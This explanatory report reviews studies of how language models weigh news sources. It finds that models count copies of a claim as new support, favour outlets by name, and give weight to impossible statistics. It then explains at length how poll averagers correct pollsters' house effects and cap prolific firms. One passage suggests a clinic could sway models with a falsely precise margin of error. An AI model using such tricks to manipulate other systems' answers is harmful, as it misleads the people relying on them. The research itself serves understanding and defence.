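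In a more realistic test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events. Showing the publishers' names changed the selections substantially, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, right-leaning articles under those outlets' names gained much of the advantage, which shows that the names had a large effect separate from the articles themselves. Whether the preference is a political bias or a fair estimate of quality depends on which outlets deserve trust, and people disagree about that.

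A strong preference for certain outlets would do less harm if it followed their accuracy, but Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* that it barely does. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that one of 132 real news sites had given a particular figure. Among figures for the same question with the same size of error, those attributed to the more reliable site moved the model's answer further in only 51–52% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. The size of the change had only tiny correlations with a site's popularity (0.07) and reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that were closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

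Publishers' names affected the models much more in Khan and colleagues' study than in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Khan and colleagues asked which article was better, which invites a judgement about reputation, while Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for a number after presenting a single claim. A publisher's name could help a page get selected without much affecting how far the model relies on its figures.

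### Newer models

The findings of Schuster and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues may not apply to current products. Their experiments used small or open models, and Schuster and colleagues required a one-letter answer with no step-by-step reasoning. Tests on more recent commercial models have had mixed results.

The best results come from Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their test, two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is 65% likely to be right. The reports from one source could be independent, exact copies or something in between. If both answers start equally likely, three independent reports that agree justify 86% confidence (0.65³ divided by 0.65³ + 0.35³), but three copies justify only 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of 5,952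 answers. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, and an open Gemma model gave them the weight of 5.5.

Opus and Sol can clearly do the arithmetic, but the prompt stated how reliable each report was, which reports shared a source and how strongly the reports depended on each other. Web pages rarely supply any of this information, so the experiment does not show that either model would detect unaided that forty news sites had carried the same press release.

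Models also differ in which facts about a source affect their choices. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models two conflicting sources with different records of past accuracy, then swapped the records. Nearly all the stronger models could identify the source with the better record. The swap changed the share of answers favouring one side by 100 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The pattern was nearly reversed for the independence of the evidence, which had an effect of 70 points for GPT-5.4, 55 for Opus 4.7 and less than 1 for GPT-6 Sol. Two chatbots could therefore read the same pages, identify the same source as more reliable, and still give different answers.

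Technical detail can also lead models to give a source more weight, even when the detail is wrong. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. When one source disagreed with the other three, adding a plausible description of its method greatly increased its influence, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. One example was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. All six models identified that flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone, but they rarely acted on it when combining sources. This suggests that a stem-cell clinic might gain influence by adding an impossibly small margin of error to its success rate.

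### Telling a model to be careful

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model, but general instructions have worked poorly. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking.

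Asking a model to rate its sources' credibility first helps a little. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, it raised the correlation between a site's reliability and the change in the model's answer to 0.09. The models' ratings matched published ones only partly, with a correlation of 0.41, and the models did not fully use those ratings in their answers. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that having a model assess its documents' trustworthiness raised gpt-oss-20b's score on a truthfulness benchmark only from 85.03 to 85.19.

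More specific instructions can change a model's behaviour a lot. When Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence as well as an organised record of the evidence, the effect of a source's past accuracy rose by 39 and 47 points. But it is hard to get a model to discount the right sources. When a note said that the copies were one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it rejected the true claims too. It had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report, so it was treating the note as a warning and not just counting the copies once.

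Pradhan and Goley similarly say that prompts to check statistics produce blanket scepticism. That seems slightly overstated for Claude Opus 4.5. On their scale, where 1 means following the dissenting source completely, such a prompt cut the model's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. The other models they tested were less selective.

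A sound rule for counting sources can make a good model less accurate. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once, using only its first report. This greatly helped Haiku when the reports were exact copies, but when the reports were independent, it made Opus and Sol discard good evidence, and their near-perfect answers became markedly less accurate. An operator would need to know how a particular model counts reports before deciding whether to correct it.

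Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training minimised

**0.2 × D(original, copy; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, copy; repetition)**

where D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those the original gave without repetition. The first term preserves the old source preferences and the second penalises any response to repetition. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in contests between government and social media. The training examples had used only newspapers and named people, so the lesson carried over to new types of source. But this was one small model reading tidy tables, where deleting the duplicate would have worked as well, as the researchers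 acknowledge.

### The default as a weighting rule

The default behaviour of the models that count copies resembles a simple sum:

**support for a claim = total of w(source type) over every passage that states it**

Here w is a prior, the weight that the model gives to a type of source before considering its record. The claim with the larger total wins. This rule describes the models' answers, not their internal workings, and it leaves out the effects of style and wording. It can still be used to estimate roughly how much weight an official name adds. In all 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested, two copies from one social media user outweighed one government table, so w(government) must be less than twice w(social media user), which means the official name added less weight than a second copy did.

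The sum doesn't account for whether two passages are independent, and one publisher can add to it any number of times. A simple poll average has the same weakness when one partisan firm publishes most of the polls.

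## How do poll averages correct for slanted and prolific pollsters?

Poll averagers estimate how far each firm's results usually differ from everyone else's and subtract most of that difference before averaging. They also limit the weight a firm can gain by publishing often. Language models that count every copy of a claim as new support lack this protection. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but deciding what to measure each firm against is harder.

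### Jackman's model

A *house effect* is a persistent difference between the results of one polling firm (a "house") and those of other firms measuring the same thing. It does not have to be deliberate. A firm that recruits people online reaches different people than one that knocks on doors. Because firms tend to keep their methods, the same error recurs in poll after poll.

Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, treated each poll as the sum of three things:

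**y = a(t) + d(j) + sampling error**

Here y is the share of the vote that a poll gives a party, a(t) is the party's true support on day t, and d(j) is the house effect of firm j. The sampling error is the random error from interviewing about a thousand people instead of the whole electorate, and it gets smaller as the sample grows.

Support can change during a campaign, so the model also has to describe how it moves. Jackman used a random walk:

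**a(t) = a(t − 1) + a random daily change**

The model treats each day's support as the previous day's plus a small change that is equally likely to be up or down. It estimates the typical size of this change from the polls, up to a limit of one percentage point. Because the model estimates support day by day, it in effect compares a firm with others polling at about the same time, so it is less likely to count a late swing in support as a firm's bias.

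Jackman applied the model to the 2004 Australian federal election. The conservative Coalition government won 52.74% of the vote, counting minor-party supporters towards whichever of the two main sides they preferred. Between mid-June and election day on 9 October, five firms published 66 polls, with more than 72,000 interviews in total. Their figures for the Coalition ran from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the results of the 22 elections between 1949 and 2001. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls.

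The model has about 120 unknowns (support on each of 114 days, five house effects and the size of the daily step), which is a lot for 66 polls. It can still estimate them because the random walk ties each day to the days on either side. The computer alternates between estimating house effects and estimating daily support. It takes a firm's house effect to be roughly the average gap between the firm's polls and the current guess at daily support. It then subtracts the house effects from the polls and runs a smooth line through the corrected results, giving larger samples more weight. Jackman's program repeated these steps 26 million times, drawing at random from the plausible values, so the spread of the draws showed how uncertain each estimate was. He also fixed support on the final day at the actual election result, since polls alone cannot separate public opinion from an error that the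 firms share.

| Firm | Interviews | House effect on Coalition share (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to +1.8 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.6 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
| Roy Morgan | Almost all face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Online, self-selected | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 |

The three telephone firms did best and the online poll did worst, although Jackman warns against blaming the internet for that result. The online respondents had volunteered to take part, which could matter more than the fact that they answered online.

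That poll was also published daily for the last four weeks of the campaign. A plain average of all the polls would have drifted towards Labor in those weeks just because the most slanted series had started coming out. The correction works the same way whether or not a pollster is trying to sway anyone, so it doesn't require assuming that the Australian National University was.

### Correcting an average while it is running

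Jackman suggested carrying the estimated house effects forward to the next campaign. Current averages mostly re-estimate them as new polls arrive. Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of the forecaster Nate Silver, keeps running averages of presidential approval and of the "generic ballot", which asks people which party they want in Congress. With no result yet to compare against, it measures each firm against the other firms:

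1. Give each poll a weight that depends on the firm's rating, the sample size and how recent the poll is.
2. Run a smooth trend line through the weighted polls.
3. Measure how far each firm's polls usually fall from the line.
4. Subtract some or all of that difference from the firm's polls, then go back to step 2 with the corrected figures.

The loop stops when another round brings no further improvement.

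The rating in step 1 depends on how accurate a firm was in past elections and whether it belongs to professional organisations that promote disclosure. Strength In Numbers' *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538* describes a similar system, which 538, the polling site Silver founded, used to grade 540 firms on accuracy and transparency in 2024. Silver's January 2026 ratings cover more than 500 firms and rank The Washington Post first, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2 in annual national pollster* (2026).

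Averagers use house effects to correct a pollster's consistent lean, and ratings to decide how much weight its polls get. If a firm always leans 3 points towards the Republicans, subtracting 3 points makes its polls useful again. If its errors vary unpredictably from poll to poll, there is no consistent lean to subtract, and an averager can only give its polls less weight.

The corrections can be large enough to change who seems to be winning. Thirty-nine days before the 2024 presidential election, Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* listed pollsters' house effects on Kamala Harris's margin. They were −2.6 points for Rasmussen Reports, +1.9 for Ipsos and almost zero for the New York Times/Siena poll. A Rasmussen poll with Donald Trump ahead by 1 point therefore entered the average as a Harris lead of about 2. In 2026 some firms leaned by as much as 6 or 7 points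 on the margin, according to the polling site FiftyPlusOne.

To limit the influence of prolific pollsters, Silver's system sets a firm's total weight by the number of voters it has contacted in a given period, up to a maximum, and divides that weight among the firm's polls. A firm that polls every day reaches the maximum quickly, after which each new poll only takes weight from its earlier ones. This is a *volume cap*, a limit on the total weight one publisher can have, however much it publishes. Silver acknowledges that the firm can still have quite a lot of influence, but it cannot gain more by publishing more polls.

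### How much of a lean to remove

A firm's first two polls might both look slanted by luck. Averagers therefore remove only part of a measured lean at first, and more as the firm publishes more polls. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it shrinks an uncertain estimate towards a default value, here zero. FiftyPlusOne publishes its formula for a firm with n polls in an election cycle:

**share of the measured lean to remove = n/(n + 5)**

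That comes to 29% for two polls, 50% for five, 80% for twenty and 91% for fifty. FiftyPlusOne also looks for leans specific to one race, but uses a constant of 20 instead of 5, because a firm that favours one party usually does so in every race.

A short derivation shows where such a formula can come from. Suppose that true house effects vary between firms with variance D² around zero, and that a single poll misses its firm's usual level by a random amount with variance S². The average gap over n polls then contains noise with variance S²/n. The best estimate of the house effect multiplies that average gap by the share of its variance that is real:

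**D²/(D² + S²/n) = n/(n + S²/D²)**

So a constant of 5 is right when S² is five times D², for example when house effects are typically 2 points and the random error of one poll is about 4.5 points. Jackman's default was much looser, allowing house effects a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That is far more than the sampling error of his polls, so his model shrank the house effects very little.

Silver's generic-ballot average starts by assuming that a poll with a partisan sponsor exaggerates the sponsor's margin by about 1.7 points. If the Democrats lead by 2, for example, a poll paid for by Democrats should show them ahead by 3 or 4. The firm's own polls gradually override this assumption. The approval averages do not use it.

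Other versions assume a larger bias, about 3 points in the 2024 presidential race and about 4 in the 2026 congressional model described by Silver Bulletin. FiftyPlusOne found that partisan polls since 1998 had overstated support for their own side by about 2 points. That may be closer to Silver Bulletin's 4 than it looks, because adding 2 points to one candidate and taking 2 from the other changes the margin by 4. FiftyPlusOne also gives partisan polls roughly half the normal weight.

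### An example with four firms

Suppose three neutral firms each publish one poll on a president's approval and find 44%, 43% and 45%. A partisan firm publishes six polls, all at 49%. The neutral firms average 44%, so the partisan firm's measured house effect is 5 points.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average all nine polls | 47.3% |
| Count each firm once | 45.25% |
| Count each firm once and remove 80% of the house effect | 44.25% |
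| Count each firm once and remove all of it | 44% |

Counting each firm once is the simplest kind of volume cap, and it removes almost two-thirds of the distortion without any estimate of house effects. Correcting for the lean alone would also work well here. Removing 80% of the lean while still counting all nine polls would give 44.7%.

Correcting for lean and capping each firm's weight together remove the reward for publishing more polls. With six polls from the partisan firm, FiftyPlusOne's formula removes only 55% of its lean, which gives an average of 44.6% if each firm counts once. If the firm then published sixty polls at 49%, the plain average would rise to 48.8%. The corrected and capped average would fall to 44.1%, because the extra polls would make the firm's lean easier to measure without giving it more weight.

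All this depends on measuring the partisan firm against the neutral ones. If the averager instead measured all four firms against their common average of 45.25%, the partisan firm's house effect would be +3.75 points, and the others' would be −1.25, −2.25 and −0.25. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so subtracting the same share of each would leave the average at 45.25%, no matter how many times the averager repeated the loop.

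A baseline that includes every pollster can therefore stop the average from jumping when the mix of firms changes, but it can't remove the slant of the whole set. Silver's generic-ballot average avoids part of this problem by leaving polls with partisan sponsors out of the baseline. It also gives highly rated firms more influence on the baseline. The published average still includes the corrected partisan polls.

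### When averagers throw polls out

Excluding every partisan poll would discard a lot of information, although it would be simpler. According to 538 figures in Good Morning America (2024), 61% of that year's House polls were partisan, which was on track to be the lowest share since at least 2008. Many House races that year had little or no nonpartisan polling.

Averagers therefore keep most slanted polls and ban only firms whose numbers they cannot trust to be real. Silver excludes pollsters that he knows or suspects have faked data. In August 2026 FiftyPlusOne permanently banned The Public Sentiment Institute, which had polled the Republican primary for governor of Florida. Public records showed that candidate James Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 for polling, which the firm had not disclosed. The firm then admitted that it had counted some respondents who chose a rival, Jay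 Collins, as Fishback voters because Collins's numbers seemed too high.

Treating invented data differently from slanted data makes sense, because subtracting a house effect assumes that a firm has measured something and that its next error will resemble its last. A firm that makes up its figures can choose a different error each time. Hiding sponsors is less serious, and if a firm that does so answers questions about its methods, FiftyPlusOne marks all its polls as partisan. FiftyPlusOne suspended another firm, Patriot Polling, for not answering.

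Aggregators exclude some fabricated polls outright, so their averages don't have to correct for them. That same month, the company Median Strategies released polls that it later admitted were entirely made up. PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* reports that the main aggregators had already left them out. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne explained that the company had not supplied basic information, such as who ran it.

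Averagers disagree about the borderline firms. Silver includes Rasmussen and Trafalgar but treats all their polls as Republican, because both have worked with Republican campaigns without fully disclosing it. The election-analysis site Split Ticket left both out in 2024.

### Does the correction make a difference?

G. Elliott Morris, who writes Strength In Numbers, ran his model of Trump's approval twice on the same polls in June 2025, once correcting for house effects and once not. With the correction, 44% of adults approved and 53% disapproved. Without it, the figures were 45% and 52%, so the correction lowered Trump's net approval by 2 points, from −7 to −9. It also moved the date when his net approval turned negative from mid-March to mid-February.

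The uncorrected model still adjusted for whom firms interviewed and how. When Morris removed those adjustments too, net approval rose to −4.

Morris's other example concerns the trend in a polling average from Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company that does not adjust its average for house effects. In early June 2025, the average showed Trump's net approval briefly turning positive, 9 points above its April low. In the first five days of the month, it had added three polls from Rasmussen and two firms polling for right-leaning websites, with Trump at +5, +1 and +1. Over the same period, The New York Times's average never showed him better than −4, and an average of only nonpartisan polls did not move.

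These comparisons show how much the correction changes the average, but not whether it makes the average more accurate, because there is no official count of presidential approval to check against. The agreement with the nonpartisan average is reassuring, but the correction partly causes it by pulling every firm towards the others.

### The 2024 argument over "flooding the zone"

The previous autumn, Simon Rosenberg, a Democratic strategist, had argued that Republican-aligned firms were publishing polls solely to shift the averages towards Trump, and listed 27 of them. Three organisations checked their own averages.

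In *Are Republican pollsters "flooding the zone?"*, McKown-Dawson (2024), who worked for Silver's newsletter, found that Harris led by 3.0 points in a simple average of October's national polls. Harris led by 2.0 points in polls from firms on Rosenberg's list and by 3.4 in the rest, so leaving out the listed firms raised her lead by only 0.4 points, even in this uncorrected average. Restricting the newsletter's corrected average to nonpartisan polls from well-rated firms instead lowered her lead, from 2.8 points to 2.6.

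538 (2024) recalculated its averages without the accused firms, using its usual method. Republican pollsters or sponsors had produced 22 of the 113 presidential polls in the seven swing states over the previous two weeks, and Democratic ones had produced none. Even so, including the accused firms had moved 538's averages towards Trump by a mean of only 0.3 points. The largest shift was in Pennsylvania, where Harris led by 0.1 points with those firms included and would have led by 0.9 without them.

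538 points out that its averages often move by 0.1 to 0.3 points in a day and the average polling error in presidential elections is 4.3 points. That is a fair answer for most states, but it is less convincing for Pennsylvania, the state most likely to decide the election, where 0.8 points separated a small lead from a tie.

Split Ticket's *Are GOP-Leaning Pollsters Biasing The Averages?* (2024) found that using only high-quality nonpartisan polls would leave each of its averages unchanged or move it towards Trump. It also found that in the 2022 Senate races, partisan polls had moved 538's final averages towards the Republicans by 0.3 points on average, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.4 points at most. They changed the apparent winner only in Pennsylvania, which the Democrat, John Fetterman, won. He led by 1.9 points in the nonpartisan polls but trailed by 0.5 in 538's full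 average. In Wisconsin, however, the nonpartisan polls alone were less accurate than the full average.

The accused firms may have influenced news coverage more than they influenced the averages. The New Republic cites a Trafalgar poll from October 2022 that put Patty Murray, a Democratic senator from Washington state, only 1.7 points ahead. The poll set off a run of stories about whether she was in trouble, but she won by 15 points. Weighting polls within an average can't help a reader who sees one of them by itself.

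In 2024, however, subtracting the lean of Republican-affiliated firms would have moved a poll average further from the result. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, found that polls in the final two weeks had overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points on average. Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than the others.

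That does not show that the Republican firms had better methods. Pasek and colleagues point out that a firm that usually publishes numbers friendly to Republicans will look good whenever the typical poll leans Democratic. The typical poll did not lean Democratic in 2022, and the same analysis for that year found no advantage for the Republican firms. An averager who had dropped the correction after 2024 would have been betting that the other firms' polls would lean Democratic again.

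### The case for a simple average

Decision Desk HQ deliberately does not adjust its average for house effects. In the statement that Morris quotes, the company argues that adjustments involve many subjective decisions, sometimes without enough data to justify one choice over another. It wants an average that represents the available polls and is easy to interpret.

This criticism has some merit. A simple average is at least easy to reproduce, whereas Silver has to choose a maximum weight and a starting bias for partisan polls and decide which firms belong in the baseline. Readers cannot easily check how each choice affects the published number.

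In a comment under the Princeton Election Consortium's *What constitutes a good poll?*, the Princeton forecaster Sam Wang wrote that adjusting each poll towards the polls as a whole would probably leave the overall median unchanged, though it could help in individual states, which have different sets of pollsters. The common baseline in the four-firm example has the same problem, which limits what a correction can achieve if the averager has no independent way to tell which firms are neutral.

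A median can also correct for some of the slant without adjusting for house effects. With one figure per firm, the median in the example is 44.5%, which is better than the average of 45.25%. But the median still needs the volume cap, because the median of all nine polls is 49%, exactly what the partisan firm reported.

The cap can also reduce the weight given to good pollsters. Pasek and colleagues found that the firms that published the most polls in 2024 had slightly smaller errors than those that published only one or two, perhaps because the prolific firms had more resources and experience. The relationship was weak, however, and an averager who removed the cap to take advantage of it would invite the kind of flood of polls that Rosenberg feared.

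There is little evidence on whether correction makes averages more accurate, but most of it favours correction. In the last weeks of the 2022 campaign, polls of the Senate races moved towards the Republicans by about 3.5 points on average. Split Ticket found that between mid-October and the end of the campaign, 538's adjusted averages became 0.5 points less accurate, while RealClearPolitics's simple averages of recent polls became 1.8 points less accurate. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjustment, because RealClearPolitics also tended to choose polls that favoured Republicans. FiftyPlusOne reports that its model, when run on the 2022 data, gave the Democrats a high chance of holding the Senate, mainly because it estimated house effects across all of a firm's races. The Democrats did hold the Senate, but this is only one election, and the account comes from the model's builders.

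Decision Desk HQ's position is also weaker than it sounds, because letting the most prolific firms have the most influence is a choice too. A reader who saw Trump's approval jump in June 2025 would naturally have assumed that public opinion had changed.

Correction reduces such false swings but doesn't eliminate them. In June 2026 the Democrats' lead in FiftyPlusOne's generic-ballot average appeared to fall from 7 points to 5 in two weeks. Strength In Numbers' *Beware phantom poll swings (and how to spot them)* explains that rounding had exaggerated the drop, which was a little over 1 point. Some of the drop was probably real, since firms such as YouGov also found a dip in their own polls. Morris attributes much of the rest to which firms had published lately. Most of the new polls came from firms that tend to give the Democrats lower numbers, and the house-effect correction had not fully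 offset this. The New York Times/Siena poll that had put the Democrats 10 points ahead was by then more than a month old.

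## What does the polling correction depend on, and does the web supply it?

The polling correction depends above all on election results, because polls alone can show how firms differ but not how much error they all share. The correction also works best when firms keep their methods stable and don't copy each other. Polls meet these conditions imperfectly, and most web publishing falls much further short.

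### Why polls cannot reveal an error they share

In Jackman's model, each poll is the sum of true support on that day, a(t), the firm's house effect, d(j), and sampling error. Pick any number c, add it to support on every day and subtract it from every house effect:

**[a(t) + c] + [d(j) − c] = a(t) + d(j)**

The c cancels, so the model predicts the same polls as before. If five firms average 50% for a party, its true support could be 50%, with the firms right on average, or 53%, with the firms 3 points too low. More polls from those firms, however many, would not show which is right. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*.

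An election result fixes c because it measures true support on one day, with no house effect. Before an election, the modeller has to choose c by assumption, usually by assuming that the house effects sum to zero, so the polls are right on average. Jackman made this assumption in a version of his paper written before the 2004 Australian election. The result showed that the five firms had understated the Coalition's support by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3).

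The table shows how the assumption would have changed his estimates. The last column adds 2.8 points to each house effect (it doesn't sum exactly to zero because of rounding).

| Firm | House effect, using the election result | House effect, assuming the polls are right on average |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −2.1 |
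| ANU/ninemsn | −5.7 | −2.9 |

Galaxy, the most accurate firm, would have looked nearly 3 points too favourable to the Coalition, and Newspoll would have looked almost perfect. The model would have put the Coalition at about 49.9% on election day, just behind Labor, but the Coalition won 52.7%.

A more cautious modeller could assume only that house effects are typically near zero. If each effect has Jackman's default standard deviation of 7.5 points and there is no election result to use, the average of five effects has a standard deviation of 7.5/√5, or 3.4 points. The 95% margin on true support is then about 6.6 points either way. More polls from the same five firms would not narrow that margin, but polls from new firms would if their errors were unrelated to those of the original five.

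### The 2026 midterms

The American midterms of 3 November 2026 are a recent example of a shared error. Silver Bulletin's final average had the Democrats 8.9 points ahead in the national House vote. The day after the election, Rothschild (2026) compared this with an expected result of roughly 13 points in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*. By 2 December the Democrats' lead had reached 14.2 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026). The average was therefore more than 5 points off, even though Silver Bulletin had corrected it for house effects.

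The miss was smaller in individual races. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by an average of 3.5 points across the national House vote and individual races for the Senate, House and governorships. The typical miss since 1998, in either direction, is about 2.8 points. Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If each race's error were independent and equally likely to favour either party, Democrats would beat their polls in at least 18 of 22 races about once in 460 elections.

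Morris blames likely-voter models, which pollsters use to estimate which respondents will turn out. His evidence is polls that his newsletter runs with the survey firm Verasight, which weight all adults so that their recalled 2024 votes match the actual result, a 1.5-point win for Trump. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points. A large voter survey found a similar margin, about 5 points for Harris, among the people who did vote in 2026. Morris therefore argues that the polls had reached the right people and that the error came from the models' turnout estimates. The models that relied most on voting history seem to have done worst.

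Cook (2026), in *A midterm result on steroids*, writes that turnout in the president's party fell more than it normally does in a midterm, while the opposition's was unusually high. There had been signs of this in July, when Strength In Numbers' *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* (2026) reported that likely voters leaned more Democratic than the public, reversing the usual pattern.

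Keeter (2026) reports in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democratic supporters were more likely to take part in polls, which contradicts the competing explanation that they were less likely to answer. Trump voters who had switched sides could still have been missing, and Morris concedes that comparing recalled votes would not reveal this. But 9% of the committed Trump voters in his final poll backed Democrats for the House, compared with 7% in the survey of actual voters, so his poll at least did not lack them.

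Other critics blame the way pollsters tried to fix their earlier errors. After underestimating Trump, many began weighting their samples to match the last election's result or the parties' overall support. Kennedy (2026), in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*, says almost 70% of national polls did this in 2024 and that it has made polls modestly more accurate. Pollsters still have to choose which target to match, and the Democrats' lead varied with that choice, according to Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026). Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, defend weighting by past vote and attribute most of the error to the likely-voter models.

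The turnout and weighting explanations overlap because in both, pollsters treat the 2026 electorate as too similar to that of 2024. Morris's figures allow a rough calculation of how large the resulting error could be. If a pollster made its likely voters match Trump's 1.5-point win when they should have favoured Harris by 5.2, the 6.7-point error in the margin would be equivalent to replacing Harris voters who make up 3.35% of the sample with Trump voters. Harris voters favoured House Democrats by 95 points and Trump voters favoured Republicans by 80, so the swap would cut the Democrats' lead by 3.35% of 175 points, or 5.9 points. That is slightly more than the whole national miss. A pollster that allowed for some change in turnout would have understated the lead by less.

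Learning from past results did not protect the averages either. FiftyPlusOne's *An updated generic ballot polling average for the election cycle* explains that its average is anchored mainly to likely-voter polls because they had been more accurate in the past. That was a reasonable choice given the evidence, but it made the average depend on the polls that used these models.

### Can the last error correct the next one?

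The error that American polls share has varied from election to election, so an averager cannot measure it once and subtract it from then on. The figures up to 2024 come from the review that Pasek and colleagues wrote for AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional body. The last figure comes from Morris, who uses a slightly different method.

| Election | Average error in the final polls' margins |
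|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 points too Democratic |
| 2018 | 0.1 points too Democratic |
| 2020 | 4.6 points too Democratic |
| 2022 | 0.6 points too Republican |
| 2024 | 2.7 points too Democratic |
| 2026 | 3.5 points too Republican |

An averager who subtracted the 2024 error from the Democrats' 8.9-point lead in 2026 would have predicted a lead of 6.2 points, 8 points below their lead in the count as of early December. RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (2025) had warned after the November 2025 state elections that the samples that had worked fairly well in 2024 would not work for the midterms.

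Australian polls have been more consistent. They understated the Coalition's share in four of the five federal elections from 2007 to 2019, and by 1.2 points on average over all five. Adding 1.2 points to the final 2022 polling average of 46.7% gives 47.9%, the share the Coalition won. Adding only the 2019 error would have given 49.2%. An averager can measure the shared error on one occasion from a single anchor, but needs several to learn whether the error lasts.

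A changing shared error also makes it easy to misjudge individual firms, because a firm's error is the shared error plus its own lean. A firm that is always 2 points more Republican than the average poll would have been only 0.7 points too Democratic in 2024 but 5.5 points too Republican in 2026, without changing its methods. This could explain why Republican-affiliated pollsters were slightly more accurate than others in 2024.

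*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports pollsters' errors in close Senate races. InsiderAdvantage, which Strength In Numbers had classed as doing partisan work, missed by an average of 4.9 points in four races and understated the Democrat in all of them. VoteHub, a site that rates pollsters, had given it an A. (Two of its polls were about two and three weeks old by election day, so a late swing may explain part of the error.) AtlasIntel, which had also stood out for accuracy in 2024, missed by an average of 2.4 points in six races. Accuracy in two elections where polls as a group erred in opposite directions is much better evidence of good methods than accuracy in one, though two elections are still not many.

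### When firms change their methods

Jackman asked all five Australian firms whether they had changed their procedures during the campaign, since a change could have altered their house effects. They told him they had not.

Over longer periods, polling firms do change their methods. In 2017 the New Zealand pollster Reid Research, which had interviewed everyone by landline, began collecting a quarter of its sample online. freerangestats.info's *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) estimated a separate house effect for the firm from that date. The change seemed to raise its figure for the National Party by about 1.5 points, with a plausible range from 0 to 3, and to lower Labour's by about 1. These estimates rely on the other pollsters having stayed the same.

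An averager who doesn't know when a firm's house effect changed can limit the average to recent polls. Mark the Ballot (2012), an Australian blog, used only the latest six months because house effects can drift. A shorter window makes the estimate respond faster, but also makes it noisier because there are fewer polls from each firm.

Election results cause some of the changes in pollsters' methods. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* says that the Center adopted this weighting in June 2025 partly because its polls and other organisations' had underestimated Trump again. A pollster should fix an error once a result exposes it, but the averager's measurement of that error then describes a method the pollster no longer uses.

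### When firms agree too closely

Averaging also works better when firms make independent errors. Their errors are less independent when they *herd*, meaning they adjust their results towards each other's, for example by choosing weights that bring an odd result into line. Firms have a reason to do this, since an error is more embarrassing when no other firm made it.

The usual test compares how much the polls vary with how much random sampling should make them vary. In a close race, a simple random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points on a party's share. If many polls of that size fall within half a point of each other, something other than sampling is making them agree. Before the 2019 Australian election, polls of the Coalition's vote varied less than random sampling should produce, and they understated its two-party share by 2.5 points.

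American polls in 2024 were also very close together, especially in the swing states, but AAPOR's tests found no evidence of herding. AAPOR attributes the agreement to the growing use of political variables in sampling and weighting. This is plausible, because when a pollster fixes the proportions of past Harris and Trump voters, chance affects only how each group votes now. If 97% of past Harris voters and 9% of past Trump voters back Democrats, as in Morris's 2026 poll, the standard error for 1,000 people falls from 1.6 points to about 0.7 (leaving aside people who did not vote last time). With errors that small, honest firms would publish very similar numbers.

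The polls would also share any mistake in the weighting targets, so an averager can't treat close agreement as a sign of accuracy, even after ruling out herding.

### Polls and web pages compared

| Condition | Election polls | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scale | Percentages of voters | Mostly prose; numbers often have different definitions |
| Shared question | Nearly the same in every poll | Each publisher chooses its own |
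| Regular anchors | A result at every election | Rare, often late, and missing for many subjects |
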